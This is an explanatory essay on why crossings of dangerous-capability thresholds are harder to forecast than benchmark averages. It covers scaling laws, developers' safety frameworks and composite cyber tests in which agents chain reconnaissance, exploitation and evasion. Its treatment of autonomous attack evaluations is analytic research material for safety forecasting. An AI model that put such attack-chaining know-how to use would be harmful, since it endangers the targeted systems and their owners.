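# Why dangerous-capability thresholds are harder to forecast than benchmark averages

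## Benchmark scores, capability thresholds and the argument in four premises

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer or a government has said it will require stronger safeguards. The best-known thresholds concern help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks that run without human guidance, and the automation of AI research. Safeguards take time to build, so a developer has good reason to want some months' warning before a model reaches such a level. Researchers can often predict a model's average score on a large test from the computing power used to train it, or from the date. They disagree about whether they can forecast threshold crossings the same way.

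A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, for testing AI models. An item might be a multiple-choice chemistry question or a program with a fault to repair. Testers give the model every item, grade its answers and take the mean, which is the benchmark average. A model that solves 350 of 500 items has an average of 70 percent. The average also depends on elicitation, which is the work testers do to bring out a model's ability through prompts, tools, compute and further training. A benchmark is saturated once the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic gave saturation as a reason to look for new ways of assessing automated research.

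Pretraining loss is another common measure, and it requires no test questions. Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. The formula is L = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next and N is the number of tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Some researchers prefer to report perplexity, which is e raised to the power L. It is in effect the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, described loss as a measure of how well a raw pretrained model compresses the information in text. Kaplan added that it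 does not depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error or score to the compute, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) used to train it. A usual form for the error, or loss, is L(C) = E + A × C^(−α), where C is the training compute and E is the error that no amount of compute removes. Researchers choose E, A and α to fit results from existing models. Suppose three small models, trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, have removable errors (the part above E) of 1.00, 0.70 and 0.49. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the removable error to 70 percent of its previous value, so the predicted removable error at 1,000 units is about 0.34. Benchmark percentages cannot exceed 100, so researchers usually fit them with a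 curve that levels off towards a ceiling.

Forecasting a score means predicting it before the larger model is trained, then comparing the prediction with the measured score. The order matters because someone who already knows the scores can adjust a curve until it fits them. Forecasts of averages over many tasks have often been accurate.

### What a threshold looks like

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each field it covers. The policy addresses severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a meaningful new risk of such harm, without ready precedent. OpenAI then needs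 safeguards during development as well, and has committed to halting development until it has specified them. A forecast would therefore be most useful for the Critical level, because testing a finished model would come too late.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates two conditions for the Critical level in cybersecurity, either of which is enough to meet the threshold. The first is that a model can, without human intervention, find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems in real use and turn them into working attacks (known as zero-day exploits) at every level of severity. The second is that, given only a broad goal, a model can devise a new strategy of attack against well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish.

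A model crosses the threshold by meeting either condition. Finding flaws across many systems and running a whole operation are different abilities, and models may acquire them at different times. The earlier date counts, so a forecaster who tracks only one ability can be late even if they forecast that ability perfectly. Neither condition specifies a score, a number of systems or a success rate. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as the first model to meet this threshold in *Path to Astra* (2026). The wording may change, since OpenAI is rewriting the whole framework as its models approach or reach the levels described in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

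Thresholds in other fields have the same form. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses one threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain, and then use, biological or chemical weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. The company will treat its AI research threshold as crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation.

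### Three kinds of forecast

People who disagree about whether AI progress is predictable may have different kinds of forecast in mind. A score forecast predicts a model's result on a named test. A date forecast predicts when some model will first have an ability. A next-model forecast predicts whether the model now in training will cross a capability threshold.

A score forecast is the easiest to check, since the test yields a number. To forecast the date a model will gain an ability, the forecaster has to know what level of the measured quantity goes with the ability and how fast that quantity will rise, and the rate can change. The research group Epoch AI maintains an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single estimate of its overall ability. The group found that growth in the best score on this index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024. At the faster pace, a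 level that the old trend put two years away arrives in a little under thirteen months. A forecaster could have been right about what a model at that level would be able to do and still have been almost a year off on the date.

Developers mostly face the next-model question, because they make decisions about safeguards one model at a time. Anthropic (2026) describes one such case in the October 2024 entry of its scaling policy's update log. An earlier version of the policy had called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", meaning that tests should give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective training compute below the dangerous level. In one field the tests did not establish this margin. Anthropic explained that its techniques could not give confident predictions, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were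 then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but allowed that quantitative predictions might become necessary. OpenAI has responded to the same uncertainty by assuming the worse answer, a sensible precaution that spares it from having to forecast. In December 2025 it announced that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity.

A score forecast is less useful for predicting whether the next model will cross a threshold when the model is close to it. Suppose, for illustration, that a threshold did correspond to 60 points on some test, and that forecasts scattered around the true score with a standard deviation of 3 points. A forecast of 45 would mean there was almost no chance of the model crossing, while an equally accurate forecast of 58 would leave about one chance in four.

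The size of a forecast error also depends on whether it is stated in points or in months of progress. To convert points to months, forecasters divide by the points gained per year and multiply by 12. Epoch AI estimated that its index rose 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and 6 points a year for other models. An error of 3.5 points is therefore three months of progress for reasoning models and seven for the rest. Measured scores are uncertain by a similar amount. Epoch's 90 percent interval for OpenAI's o3 model runs from 145.3 to 148.5, which is nearly three months of progress at the faster pace.

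A forecast error can look large in score units and small in time, or the reverse. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported OpenAI's results on a capture-the-flag exercise, a set of self-contained security tasks that a model solves by finding a hidden string. GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. A forecast that the November model would repeat the August score would have been 49 points too low, but only three months behind. With pretraining loss, a small error can correspond to a long time. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of held-out data from its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures.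 Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, so an error of 0.02 was equal to eleven months of progress at the old pace and is equal to six or seven weeks at the new one.

A threshold defined in words has no point scale, so nobody can compare a 5-point miss on a benchmark with a miss on a threshold. To judge whether thresholds are harder to forecast than averages, we have to compare how many months off the forecasts were, or the share of models that forecasters put on the right side of the line.

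### The argument

The case for greater difficulty rests on four premises.

1. The abilities behind the thresholds are composite capabilities: several subskills, each of which testers could examine alone, have to work together in one attempt.
2. The tests that come closest to these abilities contain few items.
3. Success is pass or fail. Under all-or-nothing scoring an attempt earns credit only if the whole task succeeds, and a threshold likewise has only two sides.
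4. The danger depends on the tail, that is, on the rare best or worst results, more than on the average one.

The conclusion is that forecasters will make larger errors about whether and when models cross thresholds than they make about benchmark averages.

If a dangerous capability requires several subskills, a benchmark average may rise for years while one missing subskill prevents the capability. If a test has few items, luck on two or three of them could change the score as much as a real advance would. Pass-or-fail grading would hide a model's progress toward the threshold, because an attempt that fails at the last step gets the same score as one that fails immediately. And if the threshold depends on the tail rather than the average, a forecaster could predict the average correctly and still have predicted the wrong quantity. The argument doesn't require forecasting to be impossible,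 and it doesn't depend on any single premise, since each would add some error of its own.

It matters which premises account for most of the difficulty, because better tests can remove only some of it. Testers can change the number of items and the method of grading, for example by writing more items or giving partial credit that records how far an attempt got. If most of the difficulty came from these features of tests, a developer could remove much of it by spending more on testing. The need for many subskills and the importance of rare results belong to the dangerous activity itself, so a better test would describe them more accurately without removing them.

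The argument also has a gap, because all four premises could be true and the crossing of a threshold could still be predictable. This would happen if some other quantity rises steadily and dangerous abilities appear at roughly the same level of it each time. Forecasters could then extrapolate that quantity to estimate the date. Whether any such quantity exists is an open question, but perplexity is one candidate. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Kaplan agreed that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

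Loss has trouble on both counts. Its curve has not been steady, since its pace changed sevenfold in early 2026. As for a constant level, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which value of the measure. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noted that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 had come from reasoning models and from training after pretraining. A forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed most of that progress.

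## Why the average over many tasks can be extrapolated

A benchmark average is the share of items a model solves. It rises smoothly, even if each item switches abruptly from fail to pass, because models learn to solve easy items with less training compute than hard ones. Most benchmarks have a few very easy items, a few very hard ones and many in between, so the average climbs slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near the top. The result is an S-curve when the average is plotted against the logarithm of compute.

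Item response theory, a method from psychological testing, turns this into an equation. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) give a model's chance of solving item j as σ(dⱼ(θ − zⱼ)). Here θ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the item's difficulty, dⱼ measures how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones, and σ is the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The benchmark average is the mean of these chances:

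S = (1/N) Σ σ(dⱼ(θ − zⱼ))

The study covered 6,612 checkpoints, which are saved copies of models at different stages of training, and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. Ability θ rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, though each model had its own line. A forecaster who knows how difficult the questions are can extend a model's line and use the formula to calculate its future average.

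### Why errors cancel, and when they don't

Suppose a test has 100 items, and a forecaster estimates the level of compute at which models will start to solve each one. Each estimate is off by about half an order of magnitude, or a factor of three, and the errors are independent. Models will solve some items earlier than expected and others later, so most of the error cancels in the average. The error in the average level is 0.5/√100 = 0.05 orders of magnitude, or about 12 percent.

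The predicted score at a given level of compute is a little less accurate than this, because its error comes only from the items that switch near that level. If the switching points are spread evenly over four orders of magnitude, the forecaster will mispredict about ten of the 100 items. Roughly half of these mistakes raise the predicted score and half lower it, so the score is typically off by two or three points.

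Errors that all the items share do not cancel in the average. If a forecaster assumes training methods will stay the same and they improve, the predicted date for every item will be too late. If s is the error on one item and r is the correlation between the errors on any two items, the error of the mean of N items is s × √(r + (1 − r)/N). In the example, a correlation of 0.1 raises the error of the mean from 0.05 to 0.17 orders of magnitude. Adding a million more items would reduce it only to 0.16.

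Pretraining loss is also an average, and it may be smooth for a similar reason. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that networks learn separate skills suddenly, starting with those needed most often to predict text. Suppose the frequency of the nth most common skill is proportional to 1/n². The loss remaining after a network learns the first n skills is then roughly proportional to 1/n, so it roughly halves each time the number of skills doubles. The loss curve looks smooth even though the network learns each skill suddenly. Michaud and colleagues found tentative evidence that skill frequencies in real text follow a power law of this kind. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites later work that split the loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the mean had hidden.

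This smoothness makes it hard to notice when a network gains a rare ability. In the example, the thousandth skill comes up once for every million uses of the first, so a network could learn it with almost no change in its loss.

### The forecasts of 2023

Epoch AI tested how well averages can be extrapolated in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), using results from 11 model architectures at 36 sizes, together spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. The tests were BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of language tasks, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects. Epoch first used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its size and amount of training data. It then back-tested the extrapolation by hiding the scores of the models with the most compute, fitting an S-curve to the rest, and comparing the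 curve's predictions with the hidden scores.

For the aggregate scores, predictions one order of magnitude ahead were off by 6 percentage points on average, and the error grew with distance. Single tasks were harder to predict. Epoch could forecast more than half of them with an error below 10 percent, but some forecasts were much further off, particularly for tasks with multiple-choice scoring. Epoch also found that the method needs some existing progress, because poor scores from every model give little indication of when a steep rise will begin.

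A back-test is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes such a forecast. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of its pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It based them on models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, and assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) falls as a power of compute. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and made a prediction for each. It published the result for one group, where the prediction was very accurate, and reported that the predictions for the other five were almost as accurate, with the main exception of the easiest group, on which GPT-4 scored below the prediction.

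OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of its forecast. A small model may fail such a problem every time, so its pass rate can't be estimated and the forecaster has no trend to extend. OpenAI also noted that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse as models grow. It therefore forecast performance on groups of problems that smaller models could already sometimes solve. Forecasters often can't restrict tests of dangerous capabilities in this way, because the tasks of most interest are the ones that current models fail.

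The contrast between averages and single tasks is clearest where both come from the same research project. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found that the average error over a suite of tasks fell smoothly as loss L fell, following ε − k × e^(−γL), where ε, k and γ are fitted constants. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined that project's 46 tasks one at a time. Only 18, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Small changes in set-up also mattered. Scores on a test of common-sense questions rose cleanly in one research group's experiments but moved up and down in another's, which differed in the number of answer choices, among other things.

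These results are compatible because an average can follow a smooth curve even when most of its components do not, as long as their irregularities are largely unrelated. A successful forecast of the average is therefore weak evidence that any one task in it can be forecast.

### From probability to accuracy

Accuracy is harder to predict than loss, even when the same model produces both on the same questions. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2025) explains why for multiple-choice tests, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. To calculate accuracy, graders start with the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. They convert this to an ordinary probability, and then to the correct answer's share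 of the total probability of the listed options. The model gets the question right if the correct option has the largest share.

The link with compute weakens in the later steps because they also depend on the wrong options. The table gives an invented example in which a smaller and a larger model answer one question with four options.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the correct answer | −1.20 | −0.92 |
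| Probability of the correct answer | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Probabilities of the three wrong options | 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Correct answer's share among the four options | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Result | right | wrong |

The larger model gives the correct answer a higher probability, so it is better by the measure that scaling laws predict well. It still gets the question wrong, because it also gives one particular wrong answer a much higher probability than the smaller model does.

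For each test item, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the correlation between models' compute and their scores. On ARC Challenge, a test of school science questions, about 90 percent of items had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the correct answer. Only 40 percent did when the score was the correct answer's share of the probability given to all the options, and scoring by accuracy lowered the correlations further. The Brier score gives credit for near misses, but using it did not restore the correlation lost by comparing the correct answer with the wrong ones.

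Averaging over many items doesn't fully solve this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that shifts in probability among the wrong options don't simply cancel, because a shift matters only if it lifts a wrong option above the correct one. Even a perfect forecast of the average probability on wrong answers would leave accuracy uncertain. Forecasters can avoid this by extrapolating accuracy itself, if they have enough earlier accuracy scores to establish a trend.

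### Forecasts from compute and from small models

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) tried this direct route in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They fitted the formula −log(Q) = A/C^α to scores on twelve benchmarks, where Q is accuracy, C is compute, and A and α differ between benchmarks. They then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The errors averaged 2 points, ranging from half a point on a set of science questions to 5.6 points on grade-school mathematics. Predicting accuracy directly also worked better than first predicting an intermediate quantity such as loss and then using it to predict accuracy, because the errors of the two steps compounded. The conditions were favourable, since all the models came from one laboratory using one training method, and the fit excluded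 scores less than five points above guessing.

Forecasts are less accurate when the new model differs from the old ones. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast language models' scores on 66 tasks. Given the first fifth of a training run, the network predicted the rest with an average error of 1.99 points. Standard fitted curves had an error of 3.56 points, even with the true future loss as an input. On model families the curves had not been fitted to, including one with a different architecture, their error was about four times as large as on new runs of familiar models.

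Loss predicts benchmark scores particularly poorly across different kinds of model. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on ordinary web text and compared this ranking with the models' scores on six difficult benchmarks. The correlation was 0.36, but it rose to 0.81 when they used measures of how well each model predicted the steps of a written expert solution.

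A developer also wants to know what a given amount of pretraining compute can yield after the later stages of training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this from about 7,000 model checkpoints and six benchmarks. For each amount of compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed, and fitted an S-curve to these scores. They checked whether 98 percent of the models released in the following period fell below the curve. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of 98 percent. On a set of hard mathematics problems, newer models exceeded the curve more often than the expected 2 percent.

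This test was lenient, because a curve drawn much too high would have every new model below it and still miss the 98 percent target by only two points. On another measure Zhang and colleagues used, which penalises such a curve, the S-curve's error was only about a fifth lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute. They also compared the two periods only over the range of compute that both covered. The result is therefore good evidence that the relationship between compute and the best scores can last for some months, but they did not test an extrapolation to larger models.

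Forecasts would take much less compute if researchers could make them from very small models, which many had considered unreliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. The researchers found that small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 256 combinations, the fitted law accurately predicted the larger model's loss.

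Further extrapolation failed for a statistical reason. Curves fitted to separate samples of training runs agreed near the data and diverged far from it, because each gave a different estimate of E, the error that no amount of compute removes. That estimate is sensitive to small measurement errors. Suppose three models, each with ten times the compute of the last, have losses of 3.00, 2.70 and 2.49. The improvements are 0.30 and 0.21, so the second is 70 percent of the first. If that ratio holds, the curve levels off at 2.00. If the third loss is 2.50 instead, the ratio is two-thirds and the curve levels off at 2.10. An error of 0.01 in one measurement therefore moves the final level by 0.10. A forecaster could estimate when loss will fall to 2.05 from the first set of figures, but would conclude from the second that it never will.

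Lourie, Cho and colleagues also write that models with equal loss tend to have equal abilities only if they were trained on the same data. Developers often change the data from one model to the next, which limits how useful small experiments are for predicting the next commercial model.

### Where averages fail

Benchmark averages have problems too, such as saturation, which occurs when a test can no longer tell models apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) points out that a test may still distinguish between models that match human performance. A study cited in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

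An average score is most useful for forecasting in the middle of its range. Scores on a saturated test are easy to predict, but the predictions are of little use. If all the items are equally hard, the formula from item response theory implies that a small gain in ability raises the score in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the share of items solved. This product is 0.25 at a score of 50 percent and about 0.05 at 95 percent. A one-point error at 95 percent therefore corresponds to about five times as much ability as the same error at 50 percent, and to about five times as many months if ability is rising steadily. When testers replace the saturated benchmark with a harder one, the early scores may be close to zero or to what guessing would produce, so forecasters again lack a useful trend to extrapolate.

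Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, can also raise a score without a matching rise in ability. OpenAI left BIG-Bench, one of the two tests Epoch AI had used to study predictability, out of GPT-4's reported results after discovering that parts of it had accidentally entered the training data. Contamination isn't always detectable in later models. Zhang and colleagues looked for it in 90 models by predicting the models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from their scores on an older mathematics test. Models released after the competition did slightly better than predicted, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

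The largest errors come from new training methods, which can change scores on many items at once. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, the estimated best score for models with 13 billion parameters on the hard mathematics problems rose from 3 percent to 94 percent over the period. A forecast based on model size alone would have missed almost all of that gain, and a test with more items would not have reduced the error.

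A more sophisticated method also underestimated the first reasoning models, which arrived in early 2025. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* examined whether AI judges could estimate a model's ability on hard items from its correct solutions to easy ones. The judges compared pairs of solutions, and the researchers calibrated the results on models from the previous half-year. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the error was about a fifth of that of a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the earlier ones. The underestimates occurred when the researchers applied the same method to early 2025, using judge models from late 2024.

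Surprises of this sort affect forecasts of capability thresholds too, since a training method that improves many abilities at once is likely to make dangerous ones appear sooner. They also narrow the gap between the two kinds of forecast. If a threshold behaves like one item in the earlier example, its own error is 0.5 orders of magnitude, while the 100-item average has an error of 0.05. Adding a shared error of 0.3 to both raises the totals to 0.58 and 0.30, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The threshold's error is then about twice the average's, instead of ten times.

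## Capabilities that require many subskills at once

Most dangerous abilities are composite capabilities, whose subskills have to work together, although the last comparison treated a threshold as a single test item. A complete cyberattack is one example. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes how the company, which tests models for AI developers, rates the difficulty of whole operations. The system covers finding and exploiting software flaws, reconnaissance, staying hidden, deceiving people, and planning and coordination. Biological thresholds also combine several subskills, including manual laboratory skill.

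In a benchmark average, a gain on one kind of item makes up for a loss on another, but whether subskills can make up for one another in a composite capability depends on how they combine.

### How subskills combine

Under a product rule, every step must succeed and the steps fail independently, so the chance of completing the task is the product of the chances of completing each step. Under a minimum rule, the weakest subskill sets the overall ability, so improving any other subskill doesn't raise it. Under a substitution rule, one skill can replace another, so the attempt fails only if both fail. The table applies these rules to an ability with two subskills and includes the plain average for comparison.

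| Rule | Subskills at 90% and 60% | Weaker one rises to 80% | Stronger one rises to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 54% | 72% | 60% |
| Minimum | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Substitution | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Average | 75% | 85% | 80% |

Under the product rule, small failure rates at each step can greatly reduce the success rate of a long chain. If each of 32 steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 3 percent of the time. That rises to 19 percent if each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, 52 percent at 98 percent, and 72 percent at 99 percent. A one-point error in forecasting the success rate of individual steps can therefore cause a 20-point error in the forecast for the whole chain.

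However, the number of steps in a task depends partly on how the task is described, so a success rate per step means little unless the steps are defined. *The Last Ones*, a 32-step test discussed below, also has nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). A model that passes each milestone 95 percent of the time would finish 63 percent of its runs, but the same success rate on each step would let it finish only 19 percent.

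One objection to the product rule is that failures are correlated. A model that misunderstands a network early in a run will probably struggle at many later steps, and one that understands it well will find many of them easy. Suppose the chance of success per step is 99 percent in half the runs and 91 percent in the other half. The average is still 95 percent, but about 39 percent of runs now finish, twice as many as if the steps were independent. Correlation raises the chance of finishing from the product of the steps' success rates towards the lowest of those rates, but no higher, because a chain that needs every step can't succeed more often than its least reliable step.

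The rules also affect forecasts of dates. For example, an ability might appear when the last of five subskills is good enough. If a forecaster expects all five on the same date, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 12 months, the last subskill will arrive on average about 14 months after that date. The forecaster can allow for this delay, but the remaining error has a standard deviation of about 8 months, compared with a little over 5 months for the average date of the five subskills and 12 months for any one of them.

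The date of an ability that needs five subskills is therefore harder to forecast than an average, but only by about half, and it is easier to forecast than the date of a single subskill. Needing many subskills adds much more difficulty when the forecaster doesn't know what all of them are. A subskill missing from the list can delay the whole ability for years, and the forecaster can't detect this from progress on the other five.

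### A test with 32 steps

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent, a model that works through a task by itself using software tools, must complete a whole chain of attack steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a range called The Last Ones to simulate an attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports ten runs for each of two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three times, making it the first model to complete the range.

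These figures allow a rough test of the product rule. If a run ends at its first failure and every step has the same chance of success p, the average number of completed steps is p + p² + … + p³². An average of 16 steps requires p to be about 95.3 percent, which implies that 22 percent of runs finish all 32 steps. An average of 22 requires about 97.6 percent, which implies that 46 percent finish. The observed completion rates were lower, at zero and 30 percent.

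Differences in difficulty between steps would explain why both models finished less often than this. A model that always completes 16 steps and fails at the seventeenth never finishes, but it has the same average as a model that finishes half its runs and fails at the first step in the rest. An average of 16 steps is therefore compatible with any completion rate from zero to 50 percent, and an average of 22 with any rate up to 69 percent.

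Mythos Preview's failed runs also suggest that some steps were especially hard. It completed roughly 220 steps in total, 96 of them in its three complete runs, so the other seven runs averaged about 18. If all steps had been equally hard, the failed runs would have averaged 13 or 14. The higher average is what one would expect if the main obstacles came later in the chain. Correlated failures can't explain it, since for a given average number of steps they would have increased the share of runs that finished.

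The results are only mild evidence for hard steps over equal ones, because ten runs are too few to settle the question. If Opus 4.6 had a 22 percent chance of finishing, it would still fail all ten runs in 8 or 9 percent of such tests. If Mythos Preview had a 46 percent chance, it would finish three or fewer runs about a quarter of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for three successes in ten runs is 7 to 65 percent.

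Real runs also don't end at the first failure. An agent can notice a mistake and try again until it uses up its budget, which was 100 million tokens in these tests. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with a larger budget. If each step has a 90 percent chance of success, the chance of completing 32 steps is 3 percent. Allowing two independent tries at each step raises the chance of success per step to 99 percent and the chance of completing all 32 to 72 percent.

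That calculation assumes that the first try did no harm. This was nearly true on The Last Ones, because the range had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would have set off an alert. On a defended network, one conspicuous mistake might end the operation. The same agent could therefore finish most of its runs on a range like this one but few against active defenders, even if it were equally good at each subskill in both settings.

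AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. Mythos Preview's rise from three completions to six is weak evidence by itself, because two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Still, AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can meaningfully change an estimate of what the best models can do. A developer may therefore need to update a forecast about the next model before that model is released.

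Cooling Tower also shows how a composite test can conceal a subskill. The test involves the computers that control industrial equipment, but the earlier checkpoint failed it by getting stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections. The failure was therefore weak evidence about its ability with industrial systems. Someone who took the result as a measure of industrial hacking could have expected slow progress in a skill that the model had hardly had a chance to use.

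### Isolated skills and complete operations

Irregular tests the same models on isolated skills and on whole operations. Its Atomic Challenges are single-skill tasks, which cover attacking simulated networks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evading detection. Its other suite, introduced in *CyScenarioBench*, consists of long scenarios with many dependent stages. The paper notes that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors.

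Beam is a model from the AI developer Reflection, and anyone can download its weights. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test with 40 Atomic Challenges and 10 scenarios, in which a model got credit only for producing the exact hidden string at the end. Most scenarios remained unsolved. In a separate evaluation by Irregular, Beam's average success rate on individual tasks ranged from 43 to 60 percent across categories, but it completed no scenarios.

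A product rule could produce a gap of that size. Reflection describes a scenario as reconnaissance, finding a vulnerability, developing an exploit, and the work that follows a break-in. If each of these four stages succeeded 43 to 60 percent of the time, 3 to 13 percent of attempts would succeed overall, so a handful of failures would not be surprising. But Reflection also notes that the scenarios are considerably harder than the isolated tasks, so part of the gap does not come from combining skills.

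Models with similar isolated skills can differ in their ability to carry out complete operations. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, had technical depth comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on clearly bounded tasks. But it solved none of the multi-step scenarios, while the other three models did better. Irregular attributed the difference to GLM-5.2's weaker sustained execution over long chains of dependent steps. A forecaster with only the isolated results would have overestimated GLM-5.2's ability to carry out complete operations.

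Two OpenAI models give a comparison over time. The table shows average success rates from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Complete scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Small differences in these figures mean little. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had reported scores for the older model of 98, 91 and 56 percent on the isolated skills and 28 percent on the scenarios. But the doubling of scenario success is far too large to dismiss.

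The minimum rule fails here if evasion is one of the necessary skills. Evasion was the weakest of the three skills for both models and hardly changed, so the rule predicts little change in completion. GPT-6 Astra also completed 59 percent of the scenarios, more than would be possible if a necessary step succeeded only 52 percent of the time. The scenarios must require less evasion than the isolated tasks do, or allow some way around it. Multiplying the three isolated scores does no better; it predicts a rise from 41 to 52 percent.

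Scenario success may have doubled because GPT-6 Astra improved at something the isolated tasks don't measure, such as planning, adaptation or recovery from intermediate failures, which Irregular designed the scenarios to test. Another possible explanation is that a scenario uses the same skill several times. If it needed the two improved skills three times each, their rise from 94 and 85 percent to 100 percent would by itself double the chance of finishing. The figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, the doubling would have been hard to forecast, because the isolated scores were already near their ceiling before it happened.

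Scores on complete scenarios may be more useful than scores on their parts. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI collected CyScenarioBench results from several developers after confirming with Irregular that the results were comparable. Claude Mythos 5 scored 36.7 percent, Mythos Preview 29.2 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6 percent. Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both scored zero. Together with the OpenAI results, these scores range from zero to well over 50 percent with no obvious gap.

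A composite capability tested on about ten scenarios also yields an average, which forecasters can try to extrapolate once it rises above zero. This counts somewhat against the premise that dangerous-capability thresholds are harder to forecast than benchmark averages. Until the average rises, forecasters have no trend to extend, as with the hardest problems in OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast.

#### Missing skills that people and tools can supply

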